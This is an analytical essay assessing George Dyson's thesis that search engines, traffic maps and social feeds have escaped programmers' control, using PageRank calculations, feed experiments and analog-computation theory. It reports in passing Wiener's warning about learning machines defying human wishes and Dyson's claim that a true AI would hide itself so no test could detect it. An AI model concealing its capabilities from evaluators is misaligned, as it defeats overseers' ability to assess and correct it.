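# George Dyson's Analogia thesis: the claim that control is passing to analog systems nobody programs

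## Dyson's earlier work and the meaning of analog computing, to 2015

George Dyson, an American historian of technology, argues that large networks of digital computers now behave as analog computers. Programmers write the code for each machine, but in his view nobody programs the network as a whole. He concludes that control over things like road traffic and the ordering of information is passing from programmers to systems that nobody has programmed. He put the argument in this form in two 2019 essays and in the book *Analogia* (2020), but most of its parts are older, and several came from other people.

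Dyson is the son of the physicist Freeman Dyson and the mathematician Verena Huber-Dyson. He has no scientific training. In *AI That Evolves in the Wild* (Dyson, 2019), he told a meeting of scientists that he had never done science and had dropped out of high school. His biography on Edge, a website where scientists and writers publish short essays, also lists an honorary doctorate and a history of the Aleut kayak. Two of his books are relevant to the argument. *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997) is about the idea that machines evolve and may collectively develop a mind. *Turing's Cathedral* (2012) is about the computer that the mathematician John von Neumann built at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Dyson works from old documents and by analogy, and he offers no experiments of his own, so much of his argument depends on his definitions and on how accurately he reads his sources.

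### Digital and analog

A digital computer works step by step on discrete symbols, usually strings of bits (zeros and ones). An analog computer works with quantities that vary continuously, such as a voltage or the angle of a turning shaft. Dyson (2019), in *The Third Law*, illustrates the difference with the task of finding the middle of a road. One can measure the width in some unit, say centimetres, and halve the number, and the answer will be right to the nearest unit. Or one can stretch a string across the road, mark it at the far edge and fold it in half. The string stands for the road, the fold does the division, and no rounding comes in. In an earlier version of the example, in Edge's *Analog Computing*, an essay by Dyson from about 2010, a stick takes the place of the road. There he adds a third method, which is to balance the stick: if its mass is even along its length, the stick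 serves as the computer for its own midpoint. (Real strings stretch, of course. Analog computing escapes rounding but not noise.)

Dyson concedes in both essays that no precise line divides the two kinds of computing. He also uses "analog" to describe where a system's complexity lies. In a digital computer, it lies in the program, the list of instructions that a person writes and can change. Control through such a list is programmable control. In an analog computer, Dyson writes, the complexity lies in the topology, the pattern of connections. Information travels through this pattern by pulse-frequency coding, which encodes the message in how often signals occur, not in their exact sequence.

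His standard example is the neural network, a web of many simple units that each combine signals from others and pass on a result. Brains are networks of this kind made of living cells, and engineers imitate them in software. In artificial networks, the strength of each connection is a number, called a weight. Training uses data to set these numbers, so no programmer chooses them. Trained weights are now the most familiar example of behaviour determined by connections rather than written code, and they are nearly always stored in digital computers.

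A system can be analog in one sense without being analog in the other. A folded string has a continuous quantity but hardly any topology, and a large network of on-off switches has a complex topology even if none of its quantities are continuous. Dyson's later claims about the internet rely mostly on the second sense, though they are persuasive partly because of the first.

### Machines that evolve and machines that take control

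Dyson's oldest source is "Darwin among the Machines", a letter that Samuel Butler published under the name Cellarius in *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. Butler suggested that machines were a sort of mechanical life, constantly evolving, and might one day displace humans as the dominant species. He expanded the idea into three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose people have destroyed most of their machines. Scholars disagree about how seriously he meant it. Butler himself hinted that the chapters were a parody of the misuse of analogy, which makes them an awkward source for Dyson, who also argues by analogy.

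Dyson took over the title and the premise, and replaced Victorian machinery with digital computers and the internet. He wrote in the 1997 book that a far larger growth of communication among machines lay beneath the growth of communication among people. He suspected that nature was on the side of the machines. The book is chiefly about mind, but it also contains an idea about control that he used again later. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby had held that a controller needs at least as much variety as the thing it controls. Dyson drew the converse, that people who build a sufficiently detailed model of a system tend to end up using the model to steer the system.

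The worry about control comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Gizmodo's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In* recounts that *The New York Times* commissioned an essay from him in 1949, asked twice for a rewrite, and never ran it. In the excerpt that Vice reprinted, Wiener considers machines that learn and change their behaviour with experience. He warns that every degree of independence people give such a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". Dyson writes that Wiener's warnings "appeared" in 1949. If he means this essay, it was not published for some six decades, but the error does not affect his point. He argues that the warning looked groundless because the first computers to store their own programs arrived at the same time and needed constant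 supervision by programmers.

In 1960 Wiener cited Butler again, against critics who held that a man-made machine must always remain open to human interference. He replied that Butler's machines had involved only power, whereas the new ones had moved into thinking and communication. In both texts the danger comes from what the machine can do, above all from its ability to learn. Wiener does not make the danger depend on the machine being analog. Dyson adds that condition, and he relies on von Neumann for it.

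### What von Neumann wrote about the brain

In *The Computer & the Brain*, lectures left unfinished at his death, von Neumann (1958) asks how nerves transmit numbers. His discussion appears under a heading that describes the brain's notation as "Not Digital but Statistical". A nerve fires more often when the stimulus is stronger, usually between 50 and 200 times a second, so the frequency of the pulses conveys the intensity of the stimulus. The system is crude. By his estimate it is precise to two or three decimal places, while an artificial computer would need ten or twelve for a task of that complexity. But it is also sturdy, because losing one pulse from a long train hardly changes the frequency, whereas losing one from a digitally coded number may turn the result into nonsense.

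Dyson has long built on these pages. Dyson (2005) quotes the central sentences on the statistical character of nerve messages in *Turing's Cathedral*, an essay that shares its title with his later book. By 2019 he was stating the point much more sharply. In *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, Dyson tells the meeting of scientists that von Neumann "very clearly said" that the brain computes by relative frequency, and adds that "There is no digital code."

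That is more than von Neumann wrote. He begins his discussion of the brain by observing that the nervous system is "prima facie digital", because a pulse is either present or absent, like a binary digit, and because a neuron that fires only when two others fire together performs the logical operation "and". He then adds that real neurons respond to complicated patterns of stimulation and that general electrical effects may also play a part. He still concludes that the character of the system "probably is primarily digital", and that any such effects would make it a mixed system rather than a genuinely analog one. Elsewhere in the book, he describes how digital and analog processes alternate. Nerve pulses (digital) make a muscle contract (analog), receptors sense the contraction and send new pulses (digital), and the cycle repeats. Genes and the enzymes whose formation they stimulate are another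 example.

Dyson is therefore right about the coding of quantities but wrong to cite von Neumann in support of a brain without digital parts. The correction weakens his argument less than it might seem to, because "mixed" is close to what Dyson later called a hybrid system, a network of digital computers and people that as a whole acts as an analog computer. But von Neumann does not support Dyson's step from "statistical" to "analog".

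Another passage of the same book is a problem for Dyson's argument. Dyson holds that an analog computer has no code or programming, and he treats this as a reason to think that nobody controls it. The analog machines of von Neumann's day had no code either. To set a problem on a differential analyzer, a machine that solved equations with wheels and gears, an operator connected its parts in a pattern that copied the calculation. Von Neumann observes that these connections are how "the intention of the user" gets into the machine. Their topology served as the program, and a person chose it. If nobody controls a search engine, it must be because nobody chooses its connections, and calling it analog does not show that.

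### Search engines as analog computers

Dyson found his modern example in October 2005, when engineers at Google invited him to visit for the sixtieth anniversary of von Neumann's proposal for a computer. One of his hosts told him that the company was scanning books for an AI to read. In the essay that followed, Dyson contrasts instructions in an ordinary computer with those in a living cell. The computer's instructions specify an exact place in memory, what to do with the contents, and where to go next with the result, and one wrong bit can halt the whole computation. In a cell, the instruction is more like "do this with the next copy of that which comes along", and molecules connect by fit rather than by address. He thought Google was building a system of the second kind on top of the first, so that a user could supply a piece of content and the engine would find whatever matched it, wherever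 it was stored. In *Engineers' Dreams*, a piece of fiction published by Edge in 2008, he went further and described Turing machines (idealised digital computers) being assembled at Google "into something that was not a Turing machine".

Dyson (2012) makes the full claim in *Turing's Cathedral*, where he calls search engines and social networks "analog computers of unprecedented scale". In his reasoning, reproduced in Goodreads' *Turing's Cathedral Quotes*, these systems hold information in how often things occur or connect, and in what connects to what. Dyson counts such quantities as continuous, and they tolerate noise, since one false link among millions changes very little. He compares search engines with nervous systems, describing a search engine as pulse-frequency coding for the internet and the brain as "PageRank for neurons". PageRank, Google's first method for ranking web pages,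 gives a page a high score if many pages link to it, and a higher one if those pages score high themselves. Dyson grants that the parts are digital, but argues that the computing done by the whole exceeds the complexity of the code it runs on, and that the model "constructs and updates itself".

The last step is the most important, and the essay of about 2010 explains it better than the book does. One could record who is friends with whom in a small high school by updating a database every night. Dyson's *Analog Computing* says that the only hope of doing this for 500 million people in real time is to build an analog computer, by which he means a network that its own members keep up to date. The companies that run social networks do store friendships in databases, but the users do the updating, which no clerk could do. Search is similar in that Google's ranking of a billion pages depends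 on links that other people have made, so nobody at Google writes it by hand. But programmers did write the rule that turns links into a ranking, and they can rewrite it.

The 2012 account also gives people a role in search engines. A search engine is a deterministic machine, Dyson writes, meaning that its next state follows entirely from its present state and its input, "except at those junctures where people" choose which results to click. Each click adds slightly to the machine's knowledge. Dyson identifies this with the oracle machine that Alan Turing described in 1939, a computer that works by rule until it reaches a question it cannot settle, and then receives the answer from outside. The identification is loose, because Turing's oracle supplies answers that no computation could produce, and nobody has shown that a person clicking on a link does that. It does make clear, however, that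 the unpredictability comes from the users.

The book's argument begins and ends with von Neumann. In 1951 he called the purely digital procedure "more circumstantial and clumsy than necessary" and thought that better "mixed procedures" might exist. Dyson quotes this and concludes, "Analog is back, and here to stay," which leaves out the digital half of the mixture.

### One deterministic machine and a network of them

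In 2015 Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. In *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name*, Dyson (2015) answered that no individual deterministic machine will ever think as people do. He held that creative thinking requires a machine that can make mistakes, learn, and abandon logic whenever it no longer helps. He called a non-deterministic network of deterministic machines "a different question", because at least one such network has learned to think. He presumably means the brain.

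The distinction lets Dyson be sceptical of computers and still believe in machine intelligence, but he asserts it more than he argues for it. Determinism does not prevent a machine from making mistakes or learning from examples. An artificial neural network on a single digital computer does both, even though it will make the same mistakes every time if it starts from the same numbers, sees the same data and performs its steps in the same order. It is also not obvious why many machines should differ in kind from one. If the unpredictability of a network of computers comes from its users, as the 2012 book suggests, then a single machine with users is unpredictable too, and the contrast would be between machines that receive input from the world and machines that do not.

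Dyson's reason for expecting analog systems to control as well as think is biological. In the Edge answer, he argues that before digital computers, nature used digital coding (strings of nucleotides in the genes) to store information and correct errors, but never to control behaviour. A code in which one small change alters the instructions is useful between generations, when variation is wanted, but would be a crippling handicap for controlling a body from one millisecond to the next. Dyson infers that people should worry more about control by analog computers than by digital ones, and adds that the analog ones may run as higher-level processes on digital parts. This inference is weaker than the biological argument, since nerve pulses, which von Neumann took to be digital, operate within milliseconds, and digital systems control aircraft and factory machinery without trouble.

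Dyson adds that the change is already under way. He sees processes all around whose meaning lies "in the topology of the resulting networks and the pulse frequency of connections", not in the underlying code. In his view, digital computers may come to think, but only "by growing up to become analog computers, first". He concludes that a real artificial intelligence would be intelligent enough not to reveal itself, which would mean that no test could detect it.

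By 2015 Dyson had most of his 2019 thesis, but not its central story. His 2015 answer does not mention search engines or social networks, which he had been writing about for years, or traffic maps. He expresses his fear of analog control in one sentence and gives no example of anyone losing control. His 2012 book had already noted that much of the traffic between computers consisted of instructions from one machine to another, but he had not yet turned that observation into a history in which programmers once had control and then gave it up.

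## The argument of 2019: who controls a search engine or a traffic map?

Dyson supplied that history on New Year's Day 2019. Dyson (2019), in *Childhood's End*, asks who rules over the machines, now that numbers "that do things" rule the world, and answers that nobody does. The title comes from Arthur C. Clarke's novel of 1953, in which kindly Overlords arrive on Earth with many conveniences. "It does not end well," Dyson notes. His essay is short and moves quickly, but it contains an argument in five steps:

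1. Programmers used to write the instructions for machines. The instructions controlled the machines, so the programmers controlled them too.
2. Computers multiplied until people could not write instructions fast enough. Code began to copy itself, and machines began to instruct other machines.
3. Networks of digital computers now treat streams of bits collectively, much as a vacuum tube treats a stream of electrons. As wholes, they operate as analog computers.
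4. The models that these networks hold have become the things they modelled. The search engine, for instance, no longer models human knowledge but is human knowledge.
5. So no one is at the controls.

Dyson supports the claim about programmers with a short deduction and the claim about models with examples. He asserts his other premises. He names no program that took over the writing of instructions, and he offers only comparisons with vacuum tubes and neurons to show that the networks are analog.

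The conclusion does not follow from the steps before it. If one machine instructs another, control has moved back to whoever programmed the first machine, who may still have it. If a model has become the thing it modelled, nobody controls the model only if nobody controls the thing. Dyson remarks that economies are hybrid networks of this sort and have existed for a long time, but this example is awkward for his argument. Nobody dictates the price of bread in a market economy, yet central banks and finance ministries constantly influence prices, with mixed success.

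"No one is at the controls" can mean that nobody decided the outcome, such as which page comes first or which street fills with cars. It can also mean that nobody can predict the outcome, or that nobody can change it. Dyson does not separate these claims, but one can be true without another. Forecasters can predict a storm that nobody can change, while a gambler can change the result of a throw by throwing again and still not know what will come up. Only the claim that nobody can change the outcome would justify the alarm in Dyson's essay, so his examples need checking against that claim.

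### From air defence to the traffic map

Six weeks later, in *The Third Law*, Dyson traced the pattern back to the Cold War. In 1958 the United States needed a real-time map of all commercial air traffic so that it could pick out hostile aircraft. It built SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, which led to Sabre, the first integrated system for booking airline seats in real time. Dyson says that Sabre and its successors began as a map of the available seats and ended up controlling, "with decentralized intelligence", where and when airliners would fly. He then asks whether there is a control room somewhere with someone in it, and answers, "Maybe not."

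The suggestion is odd for SAGE, which was only semi-automatic and had military crews at its consoles. It is more plausible for Sabre, but Dyson gives no evidence about how airlines set their timetables. An airline that adds flights where bookings are heavy lets its passengers shape the timetable, and in that sense nobody wrote it, but the airline can still drop a route, even one that sells well.

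The traffic map is Dyson's clearest example. A company gives drivers a live map in exchange for data on their cars' speed and position. Drivers use the map to choose their routes, which changes the traffic and therefore the map. He calls the result "a fully decentralized control system" and says its only controlling model is the traffic itself.

Dyson is right about the loop but wrong that the model is missing, at least for the years since he wrote. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (2021) describes a central neural network that Google put into production to estimate arrival times. It uses the layout of the roads and is designed to anticipate events such as rush hour. In cities like Sydney, it cut bad estimates by more than 40% compared with the system it replaced. Baidu Maps in China uses the same kind of model for its travel times, according to *Geometric Deep Learning*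 (2021).

Google has also built learned models for choosing the route. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) works on a road network of 200 million states, roughly one for each place where a driver could be. It uses two weeks of trips that people made with navigation switched on. Inverse reinforcement learning infers preferences from behaviour. The model finds a score for each stretch of road that would explain the routes drivers took, and the best route for a new trip is the path with the highest total score.

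Dyson is right that the drivers supply the knowledge in such a system. But Google decides which trips to learn from and what the model should optimise, and it can swap one model for another, as it did in Sydney. Better arrival-time predictions do not show how much any of this steers a city's traffic. Drivers can even make a forecast wrong by acting on it, because a road that looks empty on the map may soon fill up.

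Another problem for Dyson's argument is that the traffic map fits the arrival of a new controller at least as well as the loss of an old one. Before live maps, nobody told millions of drivers which way to go. Road authorities had signs, signals and closures, and drivers had habits. If enough drivers now follow one company's map, that company has an influence over traffic that no one had before.

### A search engine with three pages

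PageRank makes the question of control small enough to calculate. It imagines a reader who follows links at random and now and then jumps to some page without following a link. A page's score is the share of time that this reader spends on it. In the standard form, the score of a page p is

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

Here N is the number of pages, and the sum runs over every page q that links to p. L(q) is the number of links on q, so each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor d, usually 0.85, is the chance that the reader follows a link rather than jumping.

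Take a web of three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Each page receives 0.15/3 = 0.05 from the random jumps, which gives three equations:

- A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C
- B = 0.05 + 0.425 × A
- C = 0.05 + 0.425 × A + 0.85 × B

The first row of the table gives the solution. Each of the other rows shows the result after either the owner of page B or the operator of the search engine makes one change.

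| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original web | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |
| B links to A instead of C | 0.486 | 0.257 | 0.257 |
| Original links, but every random jump goes to A | 0.452 | 0.192 | 0.356 |

When B's owner moves a single link, A goes from just behind C to nearly twice C's score. Nobody at the search engine has changed the code, and B's owner may not have been thinking about rankings. This is Dyson's argument at its strongest, and it confirms the claim that nobody wrote the outcome.

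In the last row, every link is back where it was. The operator has changed only where the random jumps go, and A overtakes C anyway. So the operator can change the outcome without the consent of anyone who makes links.

The links do limit what a given adjustment can achieve. Suppose B has switched its link to A and the operator wants C on top. Sending every jump to C is not enough, since A still leads by 0.459 to 0.345. The operator would also have to lower the damping factor below about 0.73, so that links count for less. Those who make the links share control over the ranking with the operator, who sets the rule and can always reduce their share.

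Google's own ranking is far more complicated, but engineers still appear to control it closely. The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), an exhibit from the litigation over Google's search business, records Kim's account of the signals that go into a ranking. Engineers craft almost all of them by hand, apart from two that rely on language models. For most signals, they fit a curve to data, including users' clicks and the judgements of human raters, and then work out thresholds. According to Kim, they do this so that Google knows what to fix if something breaks. Kim started a team on page quality 17 years earlier, when "content farms" were paying students 50 cents an article to produce thousands of pages. PageRank is still used as one signal among many, and it now relates to a page's distance from "a known good source". That resembles the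 last row of the table, in which a page benefits from being close to a favoured page.

Kim was speaking to an expert witness, with Google's lawyers present, in a dispute over whether rivals should get Google's data, so Google had some reason to stress its engineers' work. But the notes also support Dyson on one point. Kim says that Microsoft's search engine relies more on machine learning, which makes it hard to know where to fix a fault, and that deep learning has made this worse. A company can therefore lose some control over a ranking because of how it chose to build it.

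### Who decides what a feed shows

Dyson's remaining case is the social network. He had already described it as a record of friendships that its members keep up to date, and in 2019 he adds that this record "becomes the social graph", the actual pattern of people's relationships. This describes how the connections arise but leaves out the feed, the ranked list of posts each user sees, where a company has the most control.

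The feed on X, formerly Twitter, is almost entirely learned rather than programmed, but it still has a few controls that matter a great deal. In a description updated in May 2026, X (2026) reports that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the ranking, along with most rules of thumb. A neural network looks at what a user has liked, answered and shared, and predicts how likely that user is to take each of 15 actions on a new post, from liking it to reporting it. The system then multiplies each probability by a fixed number, positive for a like and negative for a block, and adds up the results. Filters remove spam and violent posts, among others. Anyone at X who can change those multipliers can reorder every user's feed without retraining the network.

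Researchers outside the companies have tested the effects of reordering a feed. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 American users of X for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in revised form in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feed.

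Participants in the reduced group saw 91% fewer flagged posts than their controls. Their feelings towards the opposing party warmed by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale. In the group that saw more such posts, feelings cooled by 2.5 degrees. The researchers equate each shift with about three years of change in American attitudes, but they measured the shifts a day after the experiment and do not know whether the effects lasted. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

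By those numbers, the extension almost completely controlled whether people saw a certain kind of post but only slightly changed how they felt. Dyson writes that search engines have begun to control human thought. If search engines resemble feeds in this respect, they can control what people see much more easily than what they think.

A larger trial supports the same conclusion. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) followed 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US election and altered their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds at the same time. They compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives, which promoted content such as constructive posts or reliable news. In the pooled results for the five alternatives, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers think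 a platform could have a larger effect, because they could not alter feeds on phones or change the incentives of the people who write the posts.

They had not expected the effect on the time people spent. If a company tunes its feed to hold attention, any outside change should reduce the time people spend on it. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. So the rankings shifted polarisation in the direction their designers intended, but on one of the three platforms they changed time spent in the opposite direction to the one expected. That supports a weak form of the claim that nobody can predict the outcome.

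Changing a feed also does not necessarily undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on current issues, by about 0.12 standard deviations. Moving in the opposite direction had no such effect. The likely explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. People who had chosen a chronological feed beforehand may also differ from those who had not. The result gives Dyson some support, because someone can turn the algorithm off, but doing so does not restore the earlier state.

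None of these researchers had an operator's powers, so Meta's treatment of news is better evidence of what a company can do when it wants to. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, collected 5.2 million Facebook posts by 40 American news organisations. Between 2021 and 2024, when Meta was deliberately showing people less news, reactions to these posts fell by 78%. The outlets had not posted less, and reactions to non-news pages, such as those of shops and sports leagues, rose. Meta reversed its policy in January 2025, and reactions to news rose again. Reactions are only an indirect measure of what people saw, and this was not a randomised experiment, but such a large fall, followed by a recovery when the policy changed, is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can change the outcome.

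Meta's changes have also had unexpected results. In 2018 it pushed down posts from public pages in favour of "meaningful social interactions". Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, find that the update greatly increased the political share of what people could see, because it cut non-political posts. They studied posts from the pages and groups that 1,115 users followed, not the feeds themselves, so the finding is only suggestive. In a simulation of X, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) finds that giving everyone a chronological feed would lower engagement by 1.5 retweets per user on average. But engagement would rise in about a third of months, so an operator could not be sure whether the change would raise or lower it in a given month.

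### How readers took the essay in 2019

The journalist Nick Bilton read the essay as a warning about a few companies. In *NO ONE IS AT THE CONTROLS*, a *Vanity Fair* article, Bilton (2019) asked whether 2019 might be the year new technologies went from creepy to "potentially totalitarian". In the longer text that Low (2019) reposted on a blog in *What If Tech Leaders Have Already Lost Control Of The Technology*, Bilton fears companies that "currently control the world", but adds that they no longer control their own machines. He argues that so many engineers have worked on the code that none of them can see the whole. This is a familiar problem in large organisations and has little to do with analog computing, since it would arise just as well with ordinary programs.

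Nicolás Boullosa summarized the same essay in Edge's *Analog computing as an antidote to autonomous algorithms* (2019). In his account, Dyson diagnoses the problem and also proposes a remedy, which is to return cybernetics "to its analogue heart".

Many readers of the website Boing Boing did not understand Dyson's argument. In the comments under the site's *George Dyson* (2019), one wrote "I don't get it" and another called a central paragraph "Total word salad". A more patient reader guessed that Dyson meant neural networks that work well though nobody understands them, or perhaps the way failures spread through large, badly built networks.

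The reading of analog computing as a remedy has the least support in the text. When Dyson tells those who seek "true intelligence, autonomy, and control among machines" to look to analog computing, he means control by the machines, though out of context the line can pass for advice. In his closing paragraph, analog systems end the dominion of digital programming, and he proposes nothing to prevent it.

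Bilton was right that the essay is a warning, but he mistook its target. Dyson writes that what deserves attention is "not the success of a few companies" but what happens as their powers "escape into the wild". Bilton's mistake is understandable, because Dyson also writes that new gatekeepers "rule a growing sector of the world" by controlling the flow of information, a few lines after denying that anyone is in control. Both statements can be true if the companies own systems whose particular results they did not write, but not if nobody can change those results, because then the companies would not rule anything. The readers who found the essay confusing had noticed a real fault, though most of them blamed the passages on analog computing instead of the word "control".

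## Is it really analog? The objections of 2019 and the book of 2020

The passages on analog computing also had critics, including some who had designed computers. In August 2019 Edge published *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, the record of a meeting at which Dyson told a group of scientists that most of the interesting computation on the internet was now analog. He defined analog computing as "computing with continuous functions rather than discrete strings of code" and used an analogy from the mathematics of infinity to explain why the difference matters.

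### Two kinds of infinity

Mathematicians call an infinite collection countable if its members can be put in a numbered list with none left out. The whole numbers are countable, but the points on a line are not, because any list of them misses some. Dyson likens digital machines to the countable infinities and living things to the uncountable ones. He says the digital world remains countable however many transistors people make, while even the smallest analog system has the full power of the continuum, the unbroken line with all its points. He also says that no infinity lies between these two sizes, a conjecture known as the continuum hypothesis.

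The mathematics fits the machines badly. Dyson says that nobody has proved the hypothesis, which is true but understates the difficulty. Kurt Gödel showed in 1940 that the standard axioms of set theory cannot disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it either (in both cases, if the axioms are consistent). There is also no single extra-large size, because the collection of all subsets of a line is larger than the line, the collection of all subsets of that collection is larger again, and so on without end. The digital world, meanwhile, is finite, not countably infinite. Dyson puts its growth at 30 trillion transistors a second, or about 10²¹ a year.

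When the others pressed him, Dyson explained that he was thinking of how half of a continuous infinity is still the full infinity. But this is also true of a countable infinity. If you remove the odd numbers from the whole numbers, the even numbers that remain still make an endless list, just as long as the original.

The analogy also works against Dyson's own thesis. If nothing digital can cross the room, a network of digital computers can't cross it either, and a search engine remains a digital machine. But the argument in his essays depends on digital parts becoming an analog computer when enough of them work together. In the talk, he makes both claims within a few minutes.

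### What noise does to a continuous signal

W. Daniel Hillis, who had designed massively parallel computers, wondered whether Dyson was making too much of the distinction between continuous and discrete. "Oh, I'm definitely making too much of it," Dyson replied. Hillis said the distinction comes from noise, the random disturbance in every physical signal. Analog engineers filter noise by accepting only some frequencies. Digital engineers rule out some amplitudes, so that a voltage close to one level counts as a zero, a voltage close to another counts as a one, and voltages in between have no meaning. Either method can represent a quantity as precisely as one likes, but in practice the digital method achieves more precision, though it uses a great deal of power. Hillis called it "just an engineering trick". He also answered the argument about the halved infinity by pointing out that an analog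 signal cut in half has twice as much noise relative to its size.

Neil Gershenfeld, a physicist, said that in a given system, the amount a signal fluctuates multiplied by the power it consumes is constant, so halving the fluctuation doubles the power. The perfectly precise point on a line that Dyson had in mind would therefore take unlimited power.

Seth Lloyd, who works on quantum computing, thought that Claude Shannon had settled the matter "gloriously in 1946" (Shannon's theory actually appeared in 1948). Shannon founded information theory, and his formula for the capacity of a noisy channel is

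C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the largest number of bits a second that the channel can carry reliably. B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies available, in hertz, and S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise's. If a channel is 3,000 hertz wide, about the width of an old telephone line, and the signal is 1,000 times as powerful as the noise, the capacity is about 29,900 bits a second, since the logarithm of 1,001 to base 2 is about 9.97. Halving the signal's power reduces the capacity to about 26,900. Doubling the capacity without widening the channel would take about a thousand times the power.

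The voltage on such a line varies smoothly, but noise limits how finely the receiver can distinguish one voltage from another. A signal of this bandwidth is equivalent to 6,000 measurements a second, so 29,900 bits a second works out to about five bits per measurement, enough to tell some 32 levels apart. The receiver could use the full continuum only if there were no noise, in which case the capacity would be infinite.

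Lloyd claimed slightly more than the formula proves. It limits how much a receiver can learn from a signal, but it does not show that the machine sending the signal works digitally inside, that a digital computer could imitate it efficiently, or that nature is digital. *Are Real Numbers Real*, a page connected with the book *Plato and the Nerd*, argues that no observation could refute the idea of a digital universe, which makes the idea a matter of faith. The world may well be continuous, then, but no machine in it can use infinitely fine differences. Dyson had already come close to conceding this in *Childhood's End*, where he describes digital computers as technically analog computers that engineers have hardened against noise.

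Tom Griffiths, who studies human cognition, gave an example of discreteness arising by itself. In an experiment by Simon Kirby and colleagues, people listened to sounds from a slide whistle, which can play any pitch, and tried to reproduce them. As the sounds passed from person to person, they soon broke up into a few distinct, recurring elements. Griffiths thinks speech became discrete the same way, because separate units survive a noisy channel better. This is awkward for Dyson's view that all control in nature is analog, because people control one another largely by talking.

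### What an analog computer can compute

In 1941, before his work on noise, Shannon published the standard mathematical model of an analog machine. It idealises the differential analyzer, the machine of wheels and gears on which von Neumann based his remarks about programming by connection. The model has four kinds of part, which supply constants, add, multiply and integrate (accumulate a quantity over time). Olivier Bournez explains in a chapter of *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) that such a machine produces exactly the functions that solve equations of the form y′ = p(y), in which polynomials give the rate of change of each quantity.

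Two integrators joined in a loop are enough to make a wave:

- y₁′ = y₂
- y₂′ = −y₁

If y₁ starts at 0 and y₂ at 1, the machine traces out a sine and a cosine. Replacing −y₁ with −4y₁ in the second line makes the wave oscillate twice as fast. Bournez describes programming an analog computer as choosing the polynomials and the starting values. Dyson told the meeting that an analog control system has no program that a person could alter in one place to get a different result, but in Shannon's model a person can do this by changing a coefficient.

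In its original form, the model is weaker than a digital computer. It has to deliver the value for time t at time t, and it cannot compute some functions. One is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions and which a digital computer can calculate to any required accuracy. In *Computing with Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations*, Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2016) cite a 2007 proof that the analog model is equivalent to a Turing machine, the idealised digital computer, if it may keep running while its output approaches the answer.

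The same three extended the result to speed in *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations* (2016). They measure an analog machine's work by the length of the curve it traces, because otherwise an ideal machine could finish any task sooner just by running faster. By that measure, an analog computer can do the same tasks with a curve of polynomial length that a digital computer can do in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. So even a perfect, noise-free analog machine of this kind can't solve any problem that a digital one can't.

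Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied a theoretical machine that can do better, a network of simple units with feedback. Its power depends on what kind of number its weights are. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), whole-number weights make the network equivalent to a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states, such as a turnstile. Fractions make it equivalent to a Turing machine. With arbitrary real numbers as weights, it can solve problems that no Turing machine can.

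This looks like the power of the continuum that Dyson sought, but it comes from what someone has put into the weights. A real number has infinitely many digits, which could encode the answers to questions that no program can settle, so the network only has to read them. Noise ruins the scheme by blurring every digit after the first few. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen analysed this effect in 1998, and according to *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), analog noise reduces the computational power of such networks to that of finite automata or weaker systems.

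*Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) notes that limiting the precision of a network's values also reduces it to a finite automaton. Limiting a Turing machine's memory does the same to the Turing machine, and every real digital computer has limited memory. Physical analog and digital machines therefore don't differ fundamentally in what they can compute, and the contest between them is about speed, size and power.

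### Doing without the continuum

Hillis also complained that people use "analog" in two senses "which have nothing to do with each other". A machine may be analog because its quantities are continuous, or because its structure resembles the thing it computes, as a map resembles a landscape. A discrete circuit can be analog in the second sense. He added that people also tend to mix in a separate question, whether the algorithm is stored separately or built into the structure.

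Dyson confirmed that by analog and digital he had meant continuous and discrete, but nearly everything he said in his defence was about programs. He said that nervous systems have no programming and that people are wrong to be "so obsessed that there has to be an algorithm". Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, told him to stop worrying about analog and digital and look at organisation, which can make some problems take far less work to solve. Gershenfeld agreed that the architecture is the interesting part of both biology and computers.

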